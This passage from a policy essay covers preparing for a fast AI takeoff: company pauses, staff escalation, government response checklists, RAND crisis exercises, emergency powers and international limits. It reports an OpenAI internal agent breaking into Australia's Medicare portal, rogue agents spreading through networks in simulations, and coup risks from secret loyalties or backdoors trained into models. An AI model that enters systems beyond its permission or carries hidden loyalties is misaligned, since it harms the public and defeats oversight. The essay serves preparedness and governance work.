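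If a company's safeguards are not good enough, a coordinated pause is the best option, because competitors don't gain ground during it. Such a pause depends on competitors agreeing to it and letting others check that they comply. Until they do, the company can delay its own scale-ups for as long as its lead allows.

A company should stop if its safeguards still don't work when its lead has run out and the other companies refuse to pause. By then, continuing would add a second dangerous developer to the race without making the first any safer. A company that stops should give the government its evidence, keep its weights secure and publish its safety research, since otherwise it would lose most of its influence for little benefit. Stopping would hurt the company more than any other option, and no company is likely to do it in a crisis unless its board has agreed in advance what evidence would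 require it.

### Staff who see the problem first

Since the missed warning in May, OpenAI has written clearer rules about when staff should escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. A sensible rule would let any researcher stop a run and require someone outside the project to approve the restart. Some runs would then stop for no good reason.

Staff also need a way to go around their managers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed the agents' messages might not qualify. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models for serious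 incidents during training and testing. Without waiting for a new law, companies can protect all their staff and contractors from retaliation and let them speak directly to an embedded evaluator.

Without such protection, staff who disagree may leave. Axios lists several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. People leave jobs for many reasons, so outsiders can learn little from a resignation alone. The company also loses someone who might have spotted the next problem. At Anthropic, some senior leaders and many employees signed a public letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. But signing a letter that the company's leaders support is easier than reporting a fault in a project they want to finish. If research is moving several times faster than usual and the reporting channel receives nothing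 for months, the company should suspect that its staff don't trust the channel.

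## What a government should do in the first month

A government will usually hear of a takeoff from an AI company or someone who works at one. The sooner the news reaches a person who can act on it, the more of the first month the government can use. In a 2026 incident in Australia that did little harm, the news was slow to reach such a person.

### How long Australia waited

On 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister gave to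 parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 1 September, Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a Guardian Australia report. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for reporting security flaws. The agency that runs Medicare checked this inbox once a day, and its staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

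The table divides the delay into stages. The last two columns show how much progress companies would make during each stage, in days at the old pace, if research were going two or ten times as fast.

| Stage | Days | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach | 55 | 110 | 550 |
| OpenAI tells Australia | 29 | 58 | 290 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 9 | 18 | 90 |
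| Total | 93 | 186 | 930 |

Australia therefore received its first notice 84 days after the breach. If AI progress is twice as fast as before, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, 84 days brings as much progress as 168 days did at the former pace. If it is ten times as fast, 84 days brings more than two years' worth.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". If the law had required OpenAI to report within five days of documenting the breach, Australia would have heard 24 days earlier. The deadline would have helped only partly, because more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about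 the breach.

Australia's own systems did not detect the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

### A checklist

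The timings below are a suggestion and count from the government's recognition date.

| Step | When | Needed beforehand | Can be improvised | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one decision-maker and a deputy | First day | Agreement among ministries that this person is in charge | The office and its staff | Very low |
| Assemble a technical team of five to ten | First day | Experts with security clearance | Their tasks | Other work waits |
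| Ask companies for non-public facts | First day | A contact at each company, and ideally a legal duty to answer | The questions | Low, if the answers stay secret |
| Open secure lines to allies and rivals | First week | Tested equipment and known contacts | The messages | Allies take the next warning less seriously |
| Brief legislators | First week | Members who may see secret material | The briefing | Possible leaks |
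| Speak to the public | First week | A spokesperson, and a list of who is most exposed | The wording | Lost credibility |
| Find out what could be shut down and restored | First month | Inventories from the owners of infrastructure | The order of the checks | Staff time, but the results stay useful |
| Hold a full review | Day 30 | Stand-down conditions | Who attends | None |

Anyone in government who might receive a warning should know to pass it to the decision-maker immediately. The decision-maker needs a deputy because warnings can arrive at night, as OpenAI's email did. On the first day, the decision-maker needs the authority to summon officials and ask questions, but not yet the power to halt a company's work.

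The technical team should be able to read a log of an agent's actions and judge whether the company's explanation makes sense. A government can borrow such people from universities and security agencies, but it should clear them in advance because a security clearance can take months. Borrowing them from AI companies is riskier, because they may have to judge their own employer.

The team should ask every leading company how much faster its research is going than a year ago, how much better its internal models are than its public ones, which of its agents can reach the internet, what has gone wrong in the past three months, and which large training runs it will start in the next month. Asking every company the same questions makes an evasive answer easier to spot, because the team can compare it with frank answers from the others.

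Governments can't improvise secure communications. If AI agents have compromised the telephone network, officials will need equipment that doesn't depend on it and that they have already tested with the people they need to reach. Allies can share test results and warnings. The most important thing to tell a rival is that an accident is not an attack, and the US and China could do this through the incident channel they announced in September.

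Legislators may have to approve money or new laws within weeks, and they will do it badly if they first have to learn basic terms such as "model weights". They can be briefed on some of this years ahead, even while the timing of the threat is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting at which US Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed "no regrets" preparations with experts. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could threaten the economy and national security, though they were unsure when.

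The first public statement should cover what the government knows, what it doesn't know, what people should do and when they will hear more. It also has to be ready early, because a government that confirms a company's bad news a day later looks as if it was hiding something. In the Australian emails, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government did.

On the first day, the decision-maker should schedule the day-30 review, before anyone has a stake in continuing the emergency measures.

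### What officials did in simulations

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested such decisions in hundreds of exercises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the usual format, ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. They discuss what to recommend in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Then they learn how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again.

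*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, have spread through computer systems around the world, and are taking over factories.

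The players got stuck on who had attacked. If China had, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

The players did find measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs, they also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable, who could switch them off or what else would stop working. Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, they wanted to strike back but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting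 off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that they would destroy equipment the country needed.

Another scenario is set closer to the start of a takeoff, before any disaster has happened. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Over six runs, players struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to speed up American development and bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about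 safety were willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Both groups had the same facts, so more information about the technology would have settled only part of the disagreement.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis and spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Then a competitor published the weights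 of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had gained by dealing with a single company.

The European officials concluded that giving specific, practical information to the people most at risk was more useful than issuing a broad warning or staying silent. A hospital's IT department can act on a list of programs to update tonight, but it can do little with an announcement that AI has become more dangerous.

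*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of exercises, in which 119 participants across ten runs dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

### How far to trust a simulation

According to Girven, a co-author of the virus report, the goal of these exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". They are good at revealing what is missing. If four separate groups all try to shut down infected machines and none knows how, the country probably lacks a plan for it, and it can write one whether or not the scenario ever happens.

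The exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the scenario. They also can't show whether a response would work, because nobody built the electromagnetic weapon or tried to isolate the data centre. Players also risk nothing. A real adviser would probably hesitate longer before recommending a power grid shutdown, because they might have to explain the resulting deaths to a committee. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups consisted entirely of current or former officials.

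A more serious problem is that Smith and colleagues told players to assume that technology and its weak points would be much the same as today. That keeps a two-hour game manageable, but it leaves out the main difficulty of preparing for a takeoff, which is that the models may change before the advice reaches the president.

RAND may give future groups a tool that players of the Robot Insurgency scenario asked for, such as a way to quickly identify who is behind an attack. If those groups agree sooner and on better measures than groups without the tool, that would be a reason to pay for it.

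### Plans for a loss of control

Several published plans deal with a loss of control, the most dangerous case. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, covers the problem mostly from the point of view of governments and developers in general. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) covers China, which already has an official framework.

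China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. China's emergency law divides every response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Chinese officials therefore have a procedure to start from, which the players in most of RAND's exercises lacked.

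**Detection.** Somani and colleagues find no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and nobody can fully monitor a model whose weights are public. The researchers want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and to keep track of computing resources. The Chinese guidelines recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. That should help with public services but could miss agents running inside a company, like those that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare.

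**Escalation.** Companies' safety frameworks differ on when to raise the alarm, and Somani and colleagues find no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. China's four levels are a start. Zhang and colleagues also want China to make *frontier safety policies* compulsory. These policies tie safeguards to what a model can do, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a voluntary version with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

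Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to add protection, but a government also needs rules for incidents. It could require a company to call it within an hour if an agent enters an outside system without permission, and it could alert allies at once if the company can't stop the agent. Neither rule depends on measuring the pace of research, so a company couldn't delay the call by disputing a benchmark.

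**Containment.** Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment could fail if the AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommend fast, flexible measures and more research on what would work. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so the proposals offer less help once a takeoff is under way. The players in RAND's exercises wanted targeted shutdowns, and some suggested physical switches that an AI couldn't override remotely. A government can't install such switches in a month, but it can ask the operators of data centres, power grids and water systems what they can disconnect by hand, and for how long. It will also need contacts at foreign robot manufacturers, because many of the robots in a country come from abroad.

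**Recovery.** Before officials reconnect a network, they will need to know that the agent has gone. RAND's players wanted backups for finance, food and health care, but backups help only if they are older than the intrusion. Suppose a hospital keeps daily copies for 30 days. If an agent has been in its systems for 55 days, as long as OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach, all 30 copies may be compromised. Keeping one offline copy from each of the past twelve months would be cheap, and it would also help against ordinary criminals. The Chinese guidelines also ask companies to assess their own response after an incident. An outsider should check that assessment, for the same reasons that outside evaluators are useful before an accident.

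### What exists in December 2026

The United States nominally has a decision-maker. On 4 October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI work. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the task force will also examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under existing law.

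Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the task force has 120 days to report, or until 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. That is reasonable for a policy review but too slow for a takeoff. Clayton also has to run the intelligence agencies. In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he argues that "the risk of not being first is high". A person with that priority may be slow to pass on a warning that could lead to a pause, so the technical team should be able to brief the president directly.

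In September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not legally require the companies to tell the government anything.

The binding American rules come from the states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deadlines in the table, except Australia's, are from Zhang and colleagues.

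| Place | Rule | How soon companies must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents | From January 2027 |
| European Union | Code of Practice under the AI Act | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary, but companies outside it must show in other ways that they comply with the Act |
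| Australia | Planned AI law | Undecided | Bill due in 2027 |

The Medicare breach put nobody's life at risk, so California's 24-hour rule would not have covered it. Rules based on harm miss the small accidents that are early signs of larger ones. A better rule would require a short notice whenever an agent enters a system without permission, giving only the date, the system and a contact, with the full report to follow. Officials would have to sort through many such notices, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

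These deadlines also start only when there is an incident, so a company whose research has tripled in pace without one may have nothing urgent to report. The European code comes closest to covering this case, because companies that follow it estimate when their models might pass the highest risk level they have defined, so that authorities can plan. A government that wants to hear about a takeoff early should also ask companies how fast their research is moving.

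In China, companies must register public-facing models that could influence opinion, and must pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that the rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. A model that a company uses only for its own research could largely fall outside these rules.

Britain's AI Security Institute already employs the kind of technical staff that many governments would have to find in the first week, and it helped develop the European exercises. It should get a written guarantee of access to AI companies' internal models, so that it isn't left out as it is in *AI 2027*.

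### Countries without frontier companies

A country with no frontier AI company can't inspect a training run or order it stopped, but its hospitals and power stations can be attacked by the same AI agents as any other country's. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about ten hours. OpenAI's email went unread for 36 hours, which would have been more than enough time for an attack if he is right.

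On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the recommendations include requiring companies to report AI incidents by a deadline and giving those that do some protection from penalties. A new regulator will be able to test models independently and punish companies that break the rules. The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI from causing harm. The offence could apply to a developer that didn't take reasonable precautions, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. The federal police have not investigated OpenAI because nobody formally reported a crime.

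It is unclear how well Australia could enforce such rules against an American company that refused to cooperate, but for now it may not have to. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. A government also has some influence as a customer. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and purchasing to obtain more information, so a ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the company promises to report incidents involving its internal agents too.

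Smaller countries can share scarce experts. A few could jointly fund one team to test models and warn them all, though each would still need someone at home who understands the warnings. They can also rely on their existing emergency systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* puts AI incidents under Australia's general crisis management framework, so the staff who take the first call already know how to reach a minister at any hour. Canada has also involved people outside government. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day exercise that CIGI ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, for participants from government, universities and business.

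The cheapest preparation is an emergency line staffed around the clock. Every frontier AI company should have the number before the law requires it to call. A government can test the line by asking each company to report a fictional incident on a weekend and timing how long the report takes to reach the decision-maker.

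## Using emergency powers without concentrating power

Once a government knows about a takeoff, it may need to make a company hand over information, prioritize certain work or stop a training run. Existing emergency laws allow some of this, but a president or minister can also use them to reward allies and punish critics. A takeoff could make that abuse much harder to reverse.

### The Defense Production Act

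The main American law for directing companies is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I of the act gives the president a well-established power to put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. An AI company would have to supply the government first, but with the same model it gives everyone else, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so its limits are unclear.

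Those limits became important in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell such a product, and that the act doesn't clearly let the government order a new one. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech.

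The act doesn't clearly let a president halt a training run. A government could try to stop one by allocating the data centre's chips to other work, but courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used that principle to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

Demanding information is easier. President Biden used another part of the act, Title VII, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, though the government has since rescinded his order. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objects that this went beyond the act's text and history. A government would have a stronger legal case if it asked only about abilities with an obvious military use, such as hacking.

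The power to demand information could also have lapsed when a government needs it, because it isn't one of the Defense Production Act's few permanent provisions. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs only to 11 December 2026.

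### Other emergency laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. The act could plainly help him stop a sanctioned foreign company from renting American chips. It is much less clear that he could use it against an American company that trains its own model on its own chips. An article on the legal site Lawfare quickly dismisses the act as a basis for compulsory vetting of AI models.

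The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for the president to declare an emergency. A declaration makes available special powers in more than a hundred other laws, but the Act itself gives the president no power over companies. It also doesn't define an emergency, so lawyers dispute how far a court can question the president's judgement that one exists.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. Ministers can make regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and ordinary law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations can ban specified activities, which could include running a data centre. Lawyers could still dispute whether very fast AI research counts as an emergency before it has harmed anyone.

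Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require developers to withdraw them from the European market. These powers are harder to apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, because most of a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the market.

| Law | Could it stop a training run? | How fast governments have used it |
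|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Disputed | About three months for Biden's AI reports; nine months for a munitions agreement |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Probably only with a foreign link | President Carter froze Iran's assets ten days after the 1979 hostage-taking |
| National Emergencies Act | Not by itself | A declaration can take effect the same day |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Probably, if ministers can show an emergency | Ministers did not use it even for COVID-19; Parliament passed a new law within a week |
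| EU AI Act | It could remove a model from the market; internal research is disputed | Little record, since enforcement powers over these models date from August 2026 |

Emergency laws can be slow to use. In 2026 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act so that munitions companies could cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. Officials had been preparing this for nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Schadlow argues in *Rebooting Defense Production Act* that the Pentagon offices that handle the act are often understaffed and short of expertise, which may be one reason for such delays. The provision Trump used is one of the few in the act that never expire, and it might also let competing AI companies agree on common safeguards. Officials should draft that agreement now, because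 nine months could be most of the time they have in a fast takeoff.

### How a few people could take power

Ordinarily, nobody can seize or keep control of a country without many people's help. Officers must join a coup, soldiers must obey them and officials must keep the state running. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, points out that soldiers and police also limit a government when nobody is planning a coup. They can refuse some orders, and they may stop protecting a government that antagonises them too much.

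*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this need for cooperation. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to persuade people to do it. The same systems could also make it easier to watch opponents. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state might be able to predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it.

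The AI systems would have to obey the leader, and Davidson and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order systems that put his instructions above the law. Or an insider could train a *secret loyalty* into a model, which then behaves normally until it has a chance to help. If that model helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, so one dishonest engineer early in a takeoff could influence every later system. Forethought adds that plotters could take over military AI through hidden backdoors or a cyberattack.

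Exclusive access to the best model is a separate danger because it can help a small group that doesn't yet control a government gain power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to a company's next model and gradually uses it to do this. The group could plan, hack and write persuasive messages to key officials with a system far better than anything its opponents have. A president could use emergency powers to get the same advantage, for example by ordering a company to reserve its best internal model for the White House.

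These arguments are about what AI could make possible, and nobody has yet used it to take over a country. In the first months of a takeoff, a leader would probably still need human soldiers, since robots take time to build. Surveillance, hacking and office work are more urgent concerns because AI can take them over as quickly as software can be deployed. A coup could also fail in a way that is worse for everyone, if the AI has aims of its own and takes power instead. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this could happen because a leader who uses AI to seize power must trust it and can't easily use people to control it.

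### Narrow scope

A legislature can limit an emergency power by specifying what the government may do with it, but a government can evade the limit by stretching a vague word, such as "defense" in the Defense Production Act. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticises presidents of both parties for using an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise industries they favour. President Trump, for example, has declared oil production and refining essential to national defence and waived some of the act's requirements for supporting them, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

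In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). This would help less than it seems to, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency. It would be better to list the permitted orders, such as "stop this training run" or "report these incidents".

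Even a narrow order can be unfair. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow research at "all but a favored company". The government could do this without naming the company, for example by exempting defence work when only one company has a large defence contract. In a fast takeoff, even a three-month exemption could put that company years of progress ahead of competitors. The company could then sell, or share with the government, a model that nobody else could match.

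Favouritism under these laws is a realistic worry. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports a recent case. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). A government may choose its suppliers, but one this angry with a company shouldn't be able to halt that company's research without anyone else's approval and call it a safety measure.

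A halt should apply to every project above a certain size, including the government's own. The legislature should set that threshold in advance, so that ministers can't place it just above the computing power of a company they favour. Competitors should be able to challenge any exemption in court, and outside inspectors should check how each company is using its chips.

### An expiry date

The United States has tried expiry dates for emergencies, but presidents have easily evaded them. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Dozens of emergencies are now in force, including one over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979 and every president since has renewed.

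Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of power unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress didn't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

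Emergency measures should end unless the legislature votes to keep them. British emergency regulations lapse after seven days if Parliament doesn't approve them, and after 30 days in any case. But ministers can then make new ones, so a government with a loyal majority could keep extending its emergency powers. South Africa's constitution makes this harder. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, but each later extension needs 60% of its members.

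### Reports and court review

Reports to the legislature are useful only if they arrive in time and contain the facts that matter. A government can classify them, delay them or show them only to a few friendly members. The law may also let it withhold them. The Defense Production Act normally requires the president to notify Congress of large loans, but he can waive this requirement during a national emergency, just when Congress most needs to know. The House bill would remove that waiver. A stronger rule would end an emergency measure automatically if a report was more than a few days late. Companies and outside evaluators should also be free to tell cleared legislators directly about orders they have received, so that legislators don't have to rely only on the government for information.

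Courts can sometimes suspend a government order within days. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order. A final decision takes longer. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him just under eight weeks later. That was fast for such an important case, but a government could do a great deal with a powerful model in that time.

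A government can also avoid the courts by threatening to use an emergency power without ever issuing an order. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that having a power available is sometimes enough leverage. If a company gives in quietly, a court has no order to review. The law should require officials to record every request they make alongside such a threat, and to send the record to a judge with security clearance within two days. It should also let employees and competitors bring a case, since a favoured company has no reason to complain.

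### Rules for the government's own AI

Court rulings have force only if officials obey them, and AI systems that do officials' work may obey someone else instead. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI system may refuse only if someone has trained it to. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and publishing the instructions that govern their behavior.

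Telling an AI system to "follow the law" isn't specific enough, because in an emergency the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. The same problem applies to the words "any lawful use", which Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to put into all its AI contracts. The instructions should specify what a system does when it is unclear whether an order is lawful. For example, it could refuse to act until an official outside the chain of command has confirmed the order. Leaving the decision to the AI company isn't a full answer, because its executives would then control what an army can do. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules.

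A government could publish one set of instructions and use another, so inspectors who answer to the legislature should be able to run unannounced tests on the systems in use. They would also need the training records, because a secret loyalty wouldn't appear in any instructions and might not show up in a test.

The inspectors, like judges and journalists, will need good AI. If the government can produce thousands of pages of plausible legal argument in an hour, a court with a much weaker model will struggle to find mistakes in them. Chan and colleagues recommend buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, and giving citizens timely access to systems that can detect and document abuse.

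A government could evade a requirement to share its best model by calling it too dangerous. Sometimes it will be right, since a newspaper doesn't need a system that can design viruses. The company that built the model could remove those abilities and give courts, legislators and the press an otherwise equal version on the same day the government gets its own. They should get it directly from the company, because a version that came through a ministry might contain a backdoor or report their questions to the government.

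### Too weak or too lasting

If emergency powers are too weak, a company might refuse to shut down a data centre whose agents are attacking hospitals while lawyers argue over the wording of a 1950 law. But a president might keep overly strong powers long after the danger has passed. American presidents have renewed many emergencies, which suggests that keeping powers too long is common, though it doesn't show that doing so is usually disastrous. Most of those emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, and American elections have continued throughout.

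But the record comes from a time when every president needed millions of people to carry out his orders. A president who kept emergency powers for another year during a takeoff could use that time to put AI systems loyal to him in the army, the police and the ministries, and might then be able to ignore the next election. A takeoff also has no obvious end, so he would always have a plausible reason to renew his powers again.

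It is also easier for a legislature to add a missing power than to take back an excessive one. Britain's Parliament passed its COVID-19 law within a week, whereas the US Congress needs either the president's consent or two-thirds majorities to take back an emergency power. This is a reason to grant less at first and add more if necessary. However, a week may be too long if AI agents are spreading, so a government needs at least one strong power in advance. The legislature could let a single official stop specified computing work for 14 days, with a vote required within the first seven. The power to demand information should be permanent, because the government needs it to recognise an emergency and can't use it to take over a company.

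If the takeoff turned out to be a false alarm, a halt like this would delay research by two weeks and then end. Giving the president exclusive use of the best model would be much harder to undo, because he would keep whatever he had built with it. Legislators should be most suspicious of emergency measures that leave the government with new abilities, even when those measures seem milder than shutting down a data centre.

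## Slowing AI development and agreeing limits with rival states

A government can halt AI research at home but not abroad, so a halt in one country may let another catch up. To slow a takeoff more widely, the leading companies could slow their research together, or rival states could accept the same limits. Companies could start within days, but an agreement between states would be much harder to evade.

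### What to restrict

Some ways of slowing AI development would do little against a takeoff. If companies only delay releases, they can keep using the unreleased models for research. A cap on the computing used in each training run would do more, but software would keep improving under the cap. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, a company could get about six times as much out of the same amount of computing a year later. The cap would therefore have to tighten over time and also cover the computing that companies use to run AI systems that do research.

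The timings in the table are rough judgements.

| Option | What it would restrict | How soon | Enforcement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hold back together | Training runs and AI researchers at the companies that sign | Days to weeks | Weak, since any company can leave | Companies that stay out catch up |
| National limit | The same, for every large project in the country | Weeks if the law already allows it, otherwise months or years | Strong at home, none abroad | Slower research, and room for favouritism |
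| International agreement | The same in each country, plus chips outside inspected data centres | Months for a simple version, years for a full one | As good as the inspections | The leading country gives up some of its lead |

### Restraint by companies

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September; coordination between companies on the pace of progress; and global cooperation. A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement, but they don't limit how fast it may develop AI. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also sought coordination.

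Meta's leaders seem less united. According to ETV Bharat, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to keep control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

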